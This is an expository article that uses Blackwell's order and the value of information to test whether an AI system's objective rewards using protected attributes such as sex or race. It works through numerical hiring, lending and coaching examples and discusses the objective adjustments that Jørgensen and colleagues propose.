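# Blackwell's order and the value of information as tests of whether an AI's objective rewards using protected attributes

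## Decisions, information and protected attributes

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions about people should not improperly depend. Lenders, employers and public agencies now use AI systems to make many of these decisions or to produce the scores behind them. A common precaution is to withhold the protected attribute from the system, but the remaining data may still reveal it. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has two tools for working out whether using that information would help the system meet its objective. The value of information measures how much learning one more fact would improve the expected outcome of a decision. Blackwell's order ranks one source of information above another when every possible decision-maker would do at least as well with the first.

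A lender that never asks applicants for their race may still have their postcodes and first names. Each of these is a proxy, a permitted feature from which one can partly or wholly infer the protected attribute. The system can make this inference without anyone at the lender intending it. Training pushes a system towards whatever patterns improve its results, so if race helps to predict repayment and postcode correlates with race, the system will tend to rely on postcode. For this reason, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, reject "fairness through unawareness", the practice of leaving the attribute out.

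Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of an employer who hires on application material alone and wants as many satisfied customers as possible. The number of satisfied customers from a hire is the quality of the person's work multiplied by the hours worked. Parental leave, the protected attribute in this example, reduces those hours. The application does not mention future leave, but gender and age partly predict it, so the employer gains by guessing who will take leave and rejecting them. Jørgensen and colleagues think hiring to maximise this quantity is arguably incompatible with European Union law, which forbids treating workers less favourably for taking leave.

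A proxy can also be useful for reasons other than what it reveals about a protected attribute. A postcode, for example, helps predict the resale value of a mortgaged house whatever the race of the people living there. So proxies in a file show only that the lender could infer race. Whether the lender has a reason to do so depends on its objective.

### The parts of a decision problem

The *state* is the fact that matters to the decision but is unknown to the decision-maker, such as whether an applicant will repay. A *signal* is an observation whose distribution depends on the state. A credit history is a signal about repayment, and so is race wherever repayment rates differ between racial groups. A *policy* is a rule that maps the available information to a decision. The decision-maker or the training process maximises the expected value (the probability-weighted average) of a function called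 the *objective*.

Economists call the objective utility, and reinforcement learning researchers call it reward. Statisticians and most machine learning researchers instead use a loss, which they minimise. Börgers (2023) points out in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* that this is equivalent, since minimising a loss is the same as maximising its negative. For a system that sorts cases into classes, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, treat the true class as the state, the predicted class as the action, and the negative of the loss as the utility.

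*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) includes a small set of payoffs that shows how the parts fit together. The paper doesn't say what the numbers represent, so suppose they describe an employer placing a new recruit, who suits either office work or field work.

| Post offered | Recruit suits office work | Recruit suits field work |
|---|---|---|
| Office post | 3 | 0 |
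| General post | 2 | 2 |
| Field post | 0 | 2.5 |
| No post | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the recruit suits field work. The office post then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *p*), the general post always pays 2, and the field post has an expected payoff of 2.5*p*. The office post is best when *p* is below 1/3, the field post when *p* is above 4/5, and the general post in between. The *value function* gives the best attainable expected payoff at each belief, here the largest of the three expressions. Its graph falls, stays flat and then rises. Whatever the payoffs, the value function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a chord drawn between two of its points. This is because the expected payoff of any fixed action is a straight line in *p*, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex.

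Suppose the recruit now takes an aptitude test with three possible results, which the employer reads as "office", "unclear" and "field". People suited to office work get these results with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and people suited to field work with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These probabilities come from QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*. An employer who starts with *p* = 1/2 and applies Bayes' rule ends with a revised probability, or *posterior*, of 1/7, 1/2 or 6/7, depending on the result. The average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, is the starting belief of 1/2. Posteriors always average to the starting belief, because nobody can expect in advance that a test will shift their belief in one particular direction.

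### The value of information

Without the test, the employer offers the general post and gets 2. With the test, the employer does best by offering an office post after "office", a general post after "unclear" and a field post after "field", which gives an expected payoff of 2.25. The value of the test is the difference, 0.25.

In general the value of information is a difference between two maxima. Write *M* for what the decision-maker already sees and *S* for the extra variable:

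$$\text{value of } S \;=\; \max_{\text{policies using } M \text{ and } S} E[U] \;-\; \max_{\text{policies using } M} E[U]$$

Here *E*[*U*] is the expected value of the objective *U*. Jørgensen and colleagues use the same comparison and say a variable has value of information when the first maximum is strictly larger than the second.

The difference is never negative for a single decision-maker who maximises expected utility and may ignore the signal. Someone who sees both *M* and *S* can ignore *S*, so every policy that uses *M* alone is also available to them. The first maximum is therefore taken over a set that includes all of those policies, and it cannot be smaller than the second. The bowl shape leads to the same result, because spreading a belief out around its average can raise the average height of a convex curve but never lower it.

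This claim is about expectations, which the decision-maker forms with its own probabilities before the signal arrives. A particular test result can still mislead the employer into a worse placement. The conditions also matter, because someone who pays for a signal may end up worse off for getting it, and so may someone whose rivals change their behaviour when they learn that the signal has arrived.

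A signal can be informative and still have no value for a decision. Suppose the employer has only a crude two-result test that points to the right kind of work 60 per cent of the time. The posteriors are 0.4 and 0.6. The general post is best at both, so the employer makes the same choice as without the test. De Lara and Gossner prove in general that information has zero value exactly when some action that was best at the starting belief remains best at every posterior that can occur.

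This way of valuing information owes much to Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University. His 1966 article "Information Value Theory", reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), begins with a criticism of Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities. If losing one's whole fortune on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information, though only the loss is likely to change anyone's plans. Howard wanted a measure that also accounted for consequences.

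Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. If the company knows neither number, its best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one or both numbers. Knowing the cost raises the expected profit to 28/96, knowing the rival bid raises it to 54/96, and knowing both raises it to 56/96. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the rival bid's range is only twice as wide, because a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract.

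The value of information is usually read as the most that the decision-maker would pay for it. This holds if the objective counts money and a gain or loss of a given size always matters equally. Howard made the second condition explicit in his 1967 follow-up article, as a straight-line utility function. For someone who dislikes risk, the highest price has to be calculated separately. A clairvoyant would remove all doubt, which a real investigation rarely does, so the clairvoyant's price is also a ceiling on what any study of the same question could be worth.

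In the bidding case, the two facts are worth 1/96 and 27/96 separately but 29/96 together, more than their sum. A fact's value depends on what else the decision-maker knows. If a lender's other data already determine an applicant's race, being told the applicant's race has no value to the lender. A statement that race has or lacks value is therefore incomplete without a description of the other information in *M*.

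### Blackwell's order

The analysis so far takes one objective as given. Around 1950 the statistician David Blackwell, then at Howard University, studied the more general problem of when one signal is better than another whatever the decision-maker wants.

Suppose a clerk passes the aptitude test results on to the employer. The clerk reports "office" and "field" faithfully but has no box for "unclear", so tosses a coin to choose between the other two. A recruit suited to office work now gets an "office" report with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and a recruit suited to field work gets one with probability 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. The clerk's report is a *garbling* of the test result, which means that someone could produce it by adding noise to the result, without knowing anything else about the recruit. The report is worth 0.125 to the employer in the table, half as much as the full result.

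The amount of the loss is particular to this employer, but no employer could gain. Anyone who holds the full result can toss the clerk's coin, produce a report with the same probabilities, and follow whatever policy they would have followed on the clerk's report. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse:

Signal A is a garbling of signal B exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their objective and starting beliefs, does at least as well with B as with A.

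"Every decision-maker" covers any set of available actions and, in the words of *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "any prior and any loss function". A prior is the belief held before the signal arrives. The theorem connects a relation between signals, which is defined without reference to any objective, to a fact about all objectives.

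In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) showed that a garbling of a signal (his word is "experiment") is never better than the signal itself. He proved the converse only for two states and wrote that it was not known whether it held in general. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for signals that have finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof without that restriction.

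The argument in Börgers, for finitely many states and outcomes, uses a game. Suppose that for any choice of losses, some garbling of signal P does at least as well as signal Q, though the garbling may differ from one choice to another. In the game, one player picks a garbling of P. An opponent picks the loss attached to each outcome in each state, and tries to make the average loss higher under the garbled P than under Q. The game has an equilibrium, in which a single garbling does at least as well as Q for every choice of losses. If that garbling made some outcome more probable than Q does in some state, the opponent could attach a loss to that outcome in that state alone, and the garbling would do worse than Q. So none of its probabilities is higher than Q's, and because both sets of probabilities sum to one in each state, they must be identical, which makes Q a garbling of P.

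Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Suppose the employer can set one of two practical exercises. The field exercise is passed only by people suited to field work, and by half of them. The office exercise is passed only by people suited to office work, and again by half of them. Neither exercise is a garbling of the other, because a pass in either one makes the employer certain that the recruit suits that kind of work, and adding noise to the other exercise could not produce that certainty. For the employer in the table, the office exercise is worth 0.25 and the field exercise 0.125. If the office post is removed from the table, the employer's preference reverses, because the office exercise becomes worthless while the field exercise is still worth 0.125.

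Such conflicts are easy to find with three or more states. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) gives a general reason: if a signal blurs two states, telling them apart may be all that matters in some other decision problem. Blackwell closed his 1951 paper with an example that shows how demanding the order is. One signal has success probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states, and a second has 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. The order does not rank the first above the second, even though the first looks much better. Adding noise to the first signal always leaves its success probabilities evenly spaced, so it cannot produce the second signal's uneven ones. By the theorem, some objective, however contrived, therefore does better with the second signal. If 0.52 were 0.51, the second signal's probabilities would be evenly spaced and the first signal would rank above it.

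### One objective or all of them

The value of information is measured for one objective, while Blackwell's order compares sources of information across every possible objective. De Lara and Gossner note that a ranking that holds for everyone cannot identify who values a given piece of information more than others do. The crude 60 per cent test ranks above no test in Blackwell's order, since anyone can ignore a result. It nevertheless has no value to the employer in the table, but is worth 0.15 to an employer who has no general post to offer and must choose between office and field. Similarly, if race has no value under one lender's objective, it may still have value under another's, even with the same applicants and files.

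## When an objective pays for a protected attribute

Suppose a public employment agency decides which jobseekers to offer a coaching course. Coaching helps only people who would otherwise still be out of work in a year. Let *Y* be 1 for these people and 0 for everyone else. The agency has a file *X* on each person, with details such as qualifications and previous jobs, and it could add the person's sex, *S*. Among the jobseekers who share one particular file, half are women and half are men, and 30 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men would still be out of work without coaching. The agency would put the probability that *Y* is 1 at 0.35 if it saw only the file, and would revise it to 0.30 for a woman or 0.40 for a man if it also saw the person's sex.

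An objective rewards using the protected attribute *S* if *S* has positive value of information once *X* is known. The difference between 0.30 and 0.40 is not enough to tell whether the agency's objective does this.

### A test that covers every objective

Some objectives depend only on the decision and on *Y*. For these, the file together with *S* ranks at least as high in Blackwell's order as the file alone, because crossing out *S* is a garbling. The two rank equally exactly when *S* is independent of *Y* given *X*, meaning that people with the same file have the same outcome rate whatever their group. In that case, no such objective gains anything from *S*.

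If the rates are equal, learning *S* doesn't change the agency's probability for *Y*, so every decision has the same expected payoff and the best decision stays the same. Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026) prove this half of the result in *FairBED*, which studies how to collect data that will not teach a model to link a person's group to the quantity it predicts. If the data leave the two independent, a decision-maker who knows the group has the same best actions as one who does not, for any loss that depends on the action and the target.

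Garbling leads to the same conclusion. An agency with only the file could make up a sex for each person, drawing at random in the proportions found among people with the same file. If *S* is independent of *Y* given *X*, the made-up entries relate to the outcome just as the real ones do, so the agency can do everything with the file alone that it could do with the file and *S*.

If the rates differ, as they do here, some objective rewards using *S*. One example is a threshold problem. Suppose coaching is worth 1 to someone who needs it and costs *c* per person, so that the payoff is *Y* − *c* for coaching and 0 for not coaching. Coaching is best when the probability of *Y* exceeds the cut-off *c*. With a cut-off of 0.35, an agency that sees only the file expects a payoff of zero whatever it does. An agency that also knows each person's sex coaches only the men, for an expected payoff of 0.05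 each. Half the jobseekers are men, so *S* is worth 0.025 per jobseeker. Any cut-off strictly between 0.30 and 0.40 also gives *S* some value. If *Y* has more than two possible values, the same argument works for any one value whose probability differs between the groups.

*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states Blackwell's theorem in terms of posteriors. One signal ranks above another when its posteriors are a *mean-preserving spread* of the other's, meaning that they are more dispersed but have the same average. Learning *S* spreads a probability of 0.35 into 0.30 and 0.40. Under independence, learning *S* produces no spread.

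The test compares people with the same file, so an overall correlation between *S* and *Y* does not determine its result. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model uses applicants' degree subjects to predict whether they will pass a hiring test. Among male applicants, 80 per cent studied maths and 20 per cent statistics, and among female applicants the proportions are reversed. The pass rate is 51 per cent for maths graduates and 49 per cent for statistics graduates, regardless of sex. Men therefore pass slightly more often than women, but if the model already has the degree subject, no objective that depends only on the prediction and the result rewards it for also using sex.

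In the same example, neither squared error nor zero-one loss rewards using sex once the degree is known, but this guarantees little about the gap between predictions for men and women. Under squared error, the best predictions are 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates, and the average prediction is 0.012 higher for men than for women. Under zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, the best policy predicts a pass for every maths graduate and a fail for every statistics graduate. The gap is then 0.6, fifty times as large.

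*S* can also have value when a search for proxies would find none. Hedman and colleagues describe a target drawn from a bell curve centred on zero and a group coded as +1 or −1 with equal probability. The only observation is the product of the two, plus random noise. The observation is independent of the group, and the group is independent of the target. Knowing both the observation and the group still helps to estimate the target, because the group supplies the sign that the observation lacks. Under squared error, the best estimate without the group is always zero. Knowing the group can halve the expected error.

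### Taste and prediction

So far *S* has mattered only as a clue to *Y*, but an objective can also depend on *S* directly. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes Gary Becker's 1957 model, in which employers lose some utility for each Black worker they hire, although Black and white workers are equally productive. Economists call this taste-based discrimination and contrast it with statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps modelled in 1972. Phelps's employer cares only about productivity but has imperfect evidence of it, so the employer also uses a worker's group as a clue.

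Suppose that women and men with the same file now have the same outcome rate, 0.35, and that coaching costs 0.30. An agency that cares only about *Y* coaches everyone, expects a payoff of 0.05 per person, and gains nothing from knowing *S*. But suppose its officials dislike coaching women and count an extra cost of 0.10 for each woman they coach. The expected payoff is still 0.05 for coaching a man but is now −0.05 for coaching a woman. If the officials don't know each person's sex, these payoffs cancel out and they expect nothing from coaching. If they do know, they coach only the men and get an average of 0.025 per person. *S* is therefore worth 0.025 to them, even though it doesn't help them predict *Y*.

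*S* was worth the same to the agency that had no such dislike, a cut-off of 0.35, and rates of 0.30 and 0.40. Both agencies coach the men and not the women, so someone who saw only their decisions could not tell which agency was predicting and which was acting on its dislike.

If an objective depends directly on *S*, then *S* is part of the state in Blackwell's terms. The file alone is then as informative as the file and *S* together only if the file already determines *S*. Otherwise, some objective rewards using *S*. The simplest example is one that rewards a correct guess of the person's sex. Independence between *S* and *Y* no longer tells us whether an objective rewards using *S*, so we have to look at the particular objective.

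For a yes-or-no decision, *S* has value exactly when some file occurs for which the expected gain from acting rather than not acting is positive in one group of people with that file and negative in another. This gain includes any direct effect of *S*.

A direct dependence on *S* can therefore also remove the value of knowing *S*, so an objective can contain the protected attribute without rewarding its use. With the earlier rates of 0.30 and 0.40 and the cut-off of 0.35, adding a bonus of 0.10 to the payoff for coaching a woman makes the expected gain 0.05 for both women and men. The agency then coaches everyone and has no use for *S*. Jørgensen and colleagues use this kind of adjustment in their parental leave example. They replace an employee's working hours with the difference between those hours and the average for people with the same leave status.

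Better evidence affects discrimination based on prediction differently from discrimination based on taste. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) says that statistical discrimination may in principle shrink or vanish if the decision-maker has better information about a person's fitness for the task. If a fuller file accounted for the whole difference between the women's and men's rates, an agency that cared only about *Y* would no longer have a reason to use *S*. Officials who disliked coaching women would still have one. However, more evidence does not always make *S* less valuable. In Hedman and colleagues' example, knowing the group has no value until the noisy observation arrives.

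Competition should also separate the two. An employer who turns away productive workers out of dislike loses money, and Onuchic reports that the main theoretical criticism of Becker's model is that unprejudiced rivals should eventually take over the market. Later models weaken this criticism. If finding a job takes time, the presence of some prejudiced employers makes Black workers more willing to accept low offers, so even unprejudiced firms gain by offering them less.

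Both accounts also assume that decision-makers know the true probabilities. Onuchic surveys more recent work on discrimination based on mistaken beliefs. An agency that wrongly thought women's and men's rates differed could be willing to pay for *S* even if it had no taste for discrimination.

### When a given objective pays

If *S* and *Y* are dependent given *X*, some objective rewards using *S*, but a particular one may not. De Lara and Gossner's condition for worthless information is easier to check with their *confidence set*, the set of beliefs at which every action that was optimal at the starting belief is still optimal. Information has positive value exactly when the posterior has some chance of falling outside this set. Here the starting belief is the probability given the file, and the posteriors are the probabilities after also learning *S*. The overall value of *S* is an average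 over files, so it is positive if *S* has positive value for at least one file that occurs.

The proof starts with an action that is optimal at the starting belief. Its expected payoff is a straight line that touches the value function at that belief and never rises above it. Because the posteriors average to the starting belief, the line's average height at the posteriors equals its height at the starting belief. The value of the information is therefore the average gap between the value function and the line at the posteriors. This gap is never negative, so the average is zero only if the gap is zero at every posterior that can occur, which means the action is still optimal at all of them. The same reasoning applies to any other action that is optimal at the starting belief.

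With a cut-off of 0.50, the agency's best decision at 0.35 is not to coach, and this remains optimal for every probability up to 0.50. Both 0.30 and 0.40 are within that range, so *S* has no value. With a cut-off of 0.38, the men's probability of 0.40 falls outside the confidence set, and *S* is worth half of 0.02 (0.40 − 0.38), or 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.35, the two decisions tie and the confidence set is the single point 0.35, so any difference between the groups gives *S* some value.

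### Log loss, Brier loss and threshold problems

Many AI systems output a probability instead of choosing an action directly, and a loss measures how good that probability was. Here *p*(*X*) is the probability of *Y* given the file, and *p*(*X*,*S*) is the probability of *Y* given the file and *S*.

Under log loss, a system that reports the probability *q* incurs a loss of −ln *q* if *Y* turns out to be 1 and −ln(1 − *q*) if it turns out to be 0. The best report is the true probability *p*, and the expected loss is then the entropy, *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). The value of *S* is the expected fall in entropy:

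$$E\big[H(p(X)) - H(p(X,S))\big] \;=\; I(Y;S\mid X)$$

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information* between *Y* and *S*, a standard measure of how much *S* reveals about *Y* once *X* is known. It is zero exactly when *Y* and *S* are independent given *X*. In the agency's case, the entropy is 0.6474 at 0.35 and averages 0.6419 over 0.30 and 0.40, so *S* is worth about 0.0055 nats (the unit of information when the logarithms are natural). *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses the same derivation to show that, under log loss, the value of an AI's advice to a human is mutual information. Howard objected that Shannon's measure ignored consequences. Log loss is the objective under which Shannon's measure equals the value of information, because it rewards information itself.

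Mutual information also limits how much other objectives can reward knowing the protected attribute. Hedman and colleagues show that if a loss always lies between 0 and *L*, knowing the attribute can be worth at most *L* times the square root of half the mutual information. With the cut-off at 0.35, the agency's largest loss is 0.65, which it incurs when it leaves out someone who needed coaching. The limit is therefore 0.034, not far above the actual value of 0.025.

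The Brier loss is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, (*Y* − *q*)². The true probability is again the best report, with an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the loss with *S* from the loss without it, and using the fact that *p*(*X*,*S*) averages to *p*(*X*) among people with the same file, gives:

$$E\big[p(X)(1-p(X)) - p(X,S)(1-p(X,S))\big] \;=\; E\big[(p(X,S)-p(X))^2\big]$$

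This is the expected variance of the updated probability. The agency's probability moves up or down by 0.05, so the value of *S* is 0.05², or 0.0025. The value is zero only if *S* never changes the probability, which again means conditional independence.

In a threshold problem with cut-off *c*, the best attainable payoff at probability *p* is the larger of *p* − *c* and 0. The value of *S* is:

$$E\big[\max(p(X,S)-c,\,0) - \max(p(X)-c,\,0)\big]$$

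The value of learning *S* is positive only if, for some file, *S* would put one group strictly above the cut-off and another strictly below it. At a cut-off of 0.50, learning *S* doesn't change the best decision for any of the jobseekers in the example. But if the groups' rates were 0.45 and 0.55 among people with another file, *S* would be worth 0.025 per person.

A signal that is useless on its own can become valuable alongside other evidence. Amin and colleagues prove that the value a signal adds to existing information, divided by its value alone, can be any number from zero upwards. Their example of a very high ratio is a rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's could justify treatment by itself.

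The three objectives also respond differently to the size of the gap between the groups. In the table below, the overall rate is always 0.35. The rows use different units, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Value of *S* under | Rates 0.34 and 0.36 | Rates 0.30 and 0.40 | Rates 0.15 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.0002 | 0.0055 | 0.092 |
| Brier loss | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.040 |
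| Cut-off 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| Cut-off 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

De Lara and Gossner call a decision-maker *flexible* if their best action shifts smoothly with belief, as it does when reporting a probability. A flexible decision-maker gains roughly in proportion to the square of the change in belief. An *undecided* one starts out torn between two actions and gains in direct proportion to the change. A *confident* one has a best action that would survive a small change of belief, and gains nothing from such a change. In their insurance example, slightly better information about the risk is worthless to a customer who is far from buying cover, most valuable to one who is undecided about buying, and a little useful to one who already has cover and can adjust the amount.

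### Prediction losses cover every cut-off

For a yes-or-no outcome, the value of *S* under any objective is a weighted sum of its values in threshold problems. Blackwell showed in 1951 that any convex function of a probability can be approximated by a straight line plus positive multiples of simple functions that are flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other. The value function of a threshold problem has this shape, with its kink at the cut-off. The straight line adds nothing to the value of information, because the posteriors average to the starting belief. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar reduction to check Blackwell's order, testing signals on V-shaped scoring rules instead of on every decision problem.

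For the agency's jobseekers, the value of *S* in a threshold problem is zero up to a cut-off of 0.30, rises in a straight line to 0.025 at 0.35, and falls back to zero at 0.40. Plotted against the cut-off, this value forms a triangle with an area of 0.00125.

The Brier loss is twice the average regret in threshold problems, with all cut-offs from 0 to 1 weighted equally. Regret is the extra loss from a policy's mistakes compared with perfect decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) leaves the factor of two out of its theorem, but this doesn't affect comparisons between models. Under the Brier loss, *S* is therefore twice the triangle's area, or 0.0025.

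Log loss gives each cut-off *c* a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is largest near 0 and 1. The same difference between the two rates therefore gives *S* more value under log loss when the outcome is rare. If the rates were 0.01 and 0.11 instead of 0.30 and 0.40, the value of *S* would still be 0.0025 under the Brier loss, but would rise from 0.0055 to about 0.026 nats under log loss.

Both losses give some weight to every cut-off between 0 and 1, so some weight falls inside any gap between two groups' rates. Both therefore reward any attribute that helps predict the outcome beyond what *X* already provides. A threshold problem puts all its weight on one cut-off and rewards *S* only if that cut-off falls inside the gap. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that the practical value of learning in medical classification also depends on the threshold for intervening, and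 that moving the threshold can change which of two sources of information is more valuable. When *S* is added to *X*, moving the cut-off can remove the gain but can't turn it into a loss, so an agency that is unsure of its cut-off may not know whether it gains from *S*.

The agency could therefore train a model on log loss, which rewards using *S*, and then coach everyone whose predicted probability exceeds 0.50, a policy for which *S* is worthless among these jobseekers. Accuracy, the usual measure for evaluating classifiers, would not reveal the difference. It is the share of correct yes-or-no predictions and corresponds to a cut-off of one half. With or without *S*, the most accurate prediction for these jobseekers is that all of them will find work, which is right 65 per cent of the time. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences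 held in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure and appeared in more than half of the papers. Few papers at any of the conferences used the Brier score for evaluation, and even fewer used log loss, although developers commonly train on it.

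## The case for judging the objective

A lender could try to keep race out of its decisions by deleting every feature that reveals race, but with a detailed file this might leave very little. Jørgensen and colleagues propose changing the objective instead, so that the system gains nothing from knowing the protected attribute. Training then gives it no incentive to infer the attribute from proxies, and nobody needs to police the proxies. They first posted this proposal in 2023 and have since revised it for the *Journal of Causal Inference*.

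*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) had already applied the value of information to fairness, using it under the name "observation incentive" to examine the decisions of machine learning systems. Jørgensen and colleagues go further and treat fairness as a property of the objective itself, whatever policy is in use. They argue that forbidding some policies on grounds of fairness already changes the objective, since a ban has the same effect as a payoff of minus infinity. They would rather change the objective openly and then use the best policy under the new objective, without further restrictions.

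### Essential features

Because the value of *S* depends on what else the decision-maker knows, the test needs a fixed set of other information. Using the features that the system actually sees can give the wrong answer in either direction. If those features determine *S* exactly, *S* adds nothing, and every objective passes, even one that leads the system to discriminate through those features. If the features are biased against one group, *S* may be valuable because it lets the system correct the bias, and failing the objective for this would discourage the correction.

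Jørgensen and colleagues therefore compare *S* with the features they call *essential*, written *F*. A feature is essential if it would be a legitimate ground for the decision even if it were strongly correlated with *S*. As a check on the whole set, they say it should be illegitimate for a decision-maker who knows all of *F* to use *S* as well. For the employer in the parental-leave example, *F* is the quality of the person's work. For a hospital hiring doctors, it might be the recovery rate of the applicant's patients.

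The employer or hospital knows neither of these when it has to decide, but the test concerns a hypothetical decision-maker who knows *F*. The essential features can't include anything the decision changes, so the recovery rate here means the rate the applicant's patients would have if the hospital hired the applicant. The test doesn't apply when the protected attribute is itself a proper ground for the decision, as parental status is for child benefit.

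An objective *U* is *VoI-fair* relative to *F* (VoI stands for value of information) if

$$\max_{\text{policies using } F \text{ and } S} E[U] \;=\; \max_{\text{policies using } F} E[U]$$

This is the earlier formula for the value of *S*, with *F* in place of *M* and the value set to zero. It does not include the features that the system actually receives, so two employers with the same objective and the same pool of applicants will both pass or both fail, even if one has much fuller files.

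Jørgensen and colleagues also define a VoI-fair policy as one that is optimal under a VoI-fair objective, given the available features, and that uses only inputs with some value given its other inputs. The condition on inputs excludes some policies that tie for optimal. Suppose a college knows only which group each applicant belongs to, average ability is zero in both groups, and the payoff from admitting someone is their ability. Admitting all of one group and none of the other has an expected payoff of zero, and so does admitting nobody. Both policies are optimal, but the condition excludes the discriminatory one because knowing an applicant's group has no value.

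### Adjusting for parental leave

Jørgensen and colleagues write the employer's objective in the parental-leave example as *D* × *Q* × *W*, where *D* is 1 for a hire and 0 for a rejection, *Q* is the quality of the person's work and *W* is the hours worked. In this example, hiring costs nothing and places are unlimited, so if quality and hours are never negative, the best policy is to hire everyone, and predicting leave has no value. The incentive they describe arises only if hiring has a cost or places are limited.

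Suppose each hire costs the equivalent of 1,200 satisfied customers. People who take leave work 1,000 hours in the year, everyone else works 1,600, and half of the applicants at each level of quality will take leave. An applicant who satisfies one customer an hour is expected to satisfy 1,300 customers, for a net value of 1,300 − 1,200 = 100, so an employer who knows only the applicant's quality hires them. An employer who also knows about leave hires only those who won't take it. Each of those hires has a net value of 1,600 − 1,200 = 400, which averages 200 across all applicants of this quality. Knowing whether such an applicant will take leave is therefore worth 100, and the objective is not VoI-fair relative to *Q*.

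The real employer sees only an application, not the applicant's quality or whether they will take leave. Suppose two applicants have the same expected quality of one customer an hour, but their age and gender suggest a 10 per cent chance of leave for one and 90 per cent for the other, so their expected hours are 1,540 and 1,060. The employer hires the first and rejects the second.

Jørgensen and colleagues repair the objective by measuring hours against the average for people with the same leave status:

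$$D \cdot Q \cdot \big(W - E[W \mid S]\big)$$

If hours are independent of quality among people with the same leave status, this makes the objective VoI-fair, but it also removes the reason to hire good workers. Adjusted hours then average zero at every level of quality, so every hire has an expected value of zero, and the employer hires nobody if there is a hiring cost.

Adding back the average hours of all applicants cures this:

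$$D \cdot Q \cdot \big(W - E[W \mid S] + E[W]\big)$$

A hire of quality *Q* now has an expected value of 1,300*Q*, less the hiring cost, whether or not the person takes leave. The employer again prefers better workers, and information about leave has no value once quality is known. The two applicants with different chances of leave both count as 1,300 expected hours, and the employer hires both. If the application predicts hours only by predicting leave, age and gender affect the decision only if they help to predict quality. The application still contains the proxies, but the employer no longer gains by using them to guess who will take leave, which is the promised result of the proposal.

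If hours depend on quality differently for people who take leave and people who don't, the adjustment has to be made at each level of quality. It subtracts the average hours of people with the same quality and leave status, then adds back the average for everyone of that quality. The expected value of a hire is then the same in both groups at every level of quality.

A simpler option is to count satisfied customers per hour and ignore total hours worked. But an employer may reasonably care if someone is often absent without being on leave. Under the adjusted objective, a person who works fewer hours than others with the same leave status still scores lower.

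The adjustment needs data on who took leave, even if the hiring policy never sees it. This is a practical obstacle for many protected attributes. *Fairness* (Fahrenwaldt, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), which Jørgensen co-wrote, summarises a workshop on insurance. It points out that many notions of fairness require data on protected attributes, which organisations usually have only in part or not at all.

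### Reading the answer from a graph

We can sometimes tell that an objective is VoI-fair without any numbers if we know which variables affect which. A *causal influence diagram* has one node for the decision, one for the objective, and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. To test the objective, we replace all the arrows into the decision with arrows from the essential features only. This represents the hypothetical decision-maker who knows only *F*. We then check every path between *S* and the objective, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

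Knowing *F* blocks a path between *S* and the objective if the path runs through an essential feature, unless two of the path's arrows point into that feature. A variable that two of the path's arrows point into is a common effect of its neighbours on the path. It blocks the path by itself, unless it is an essential feature or leads to one. In those cases, knowing *F* can make the causes informative about each other. For example, if the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. If every path is blocked, *F* *d-separates* *S* from the objective, and the objective is VoI-fair.

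For the original parental-leave objective, the path from leave to hours to the objective contains no essential feature, so it is open. For customers per hour, the only arrows into the objective come from quality and the decision, so any path from leave must pass through one of these, and knowing quality blocks it. An objective that depends only on *F* and the decision is always VoI-fair, because someone who knows *F* already knows the payoff of every possible decision and can learn nothing more about the payoffs from *S*.

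An open path doesn't show that a particular objective is unfair. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proved that the graphical criterion for the value of information is complete, meaning that when a path is open, some combination of probabilities and objective with the same arrows gives *S* positive value. The actual combination may not be one of them. The test based on Blackwell's order has the same limitation.

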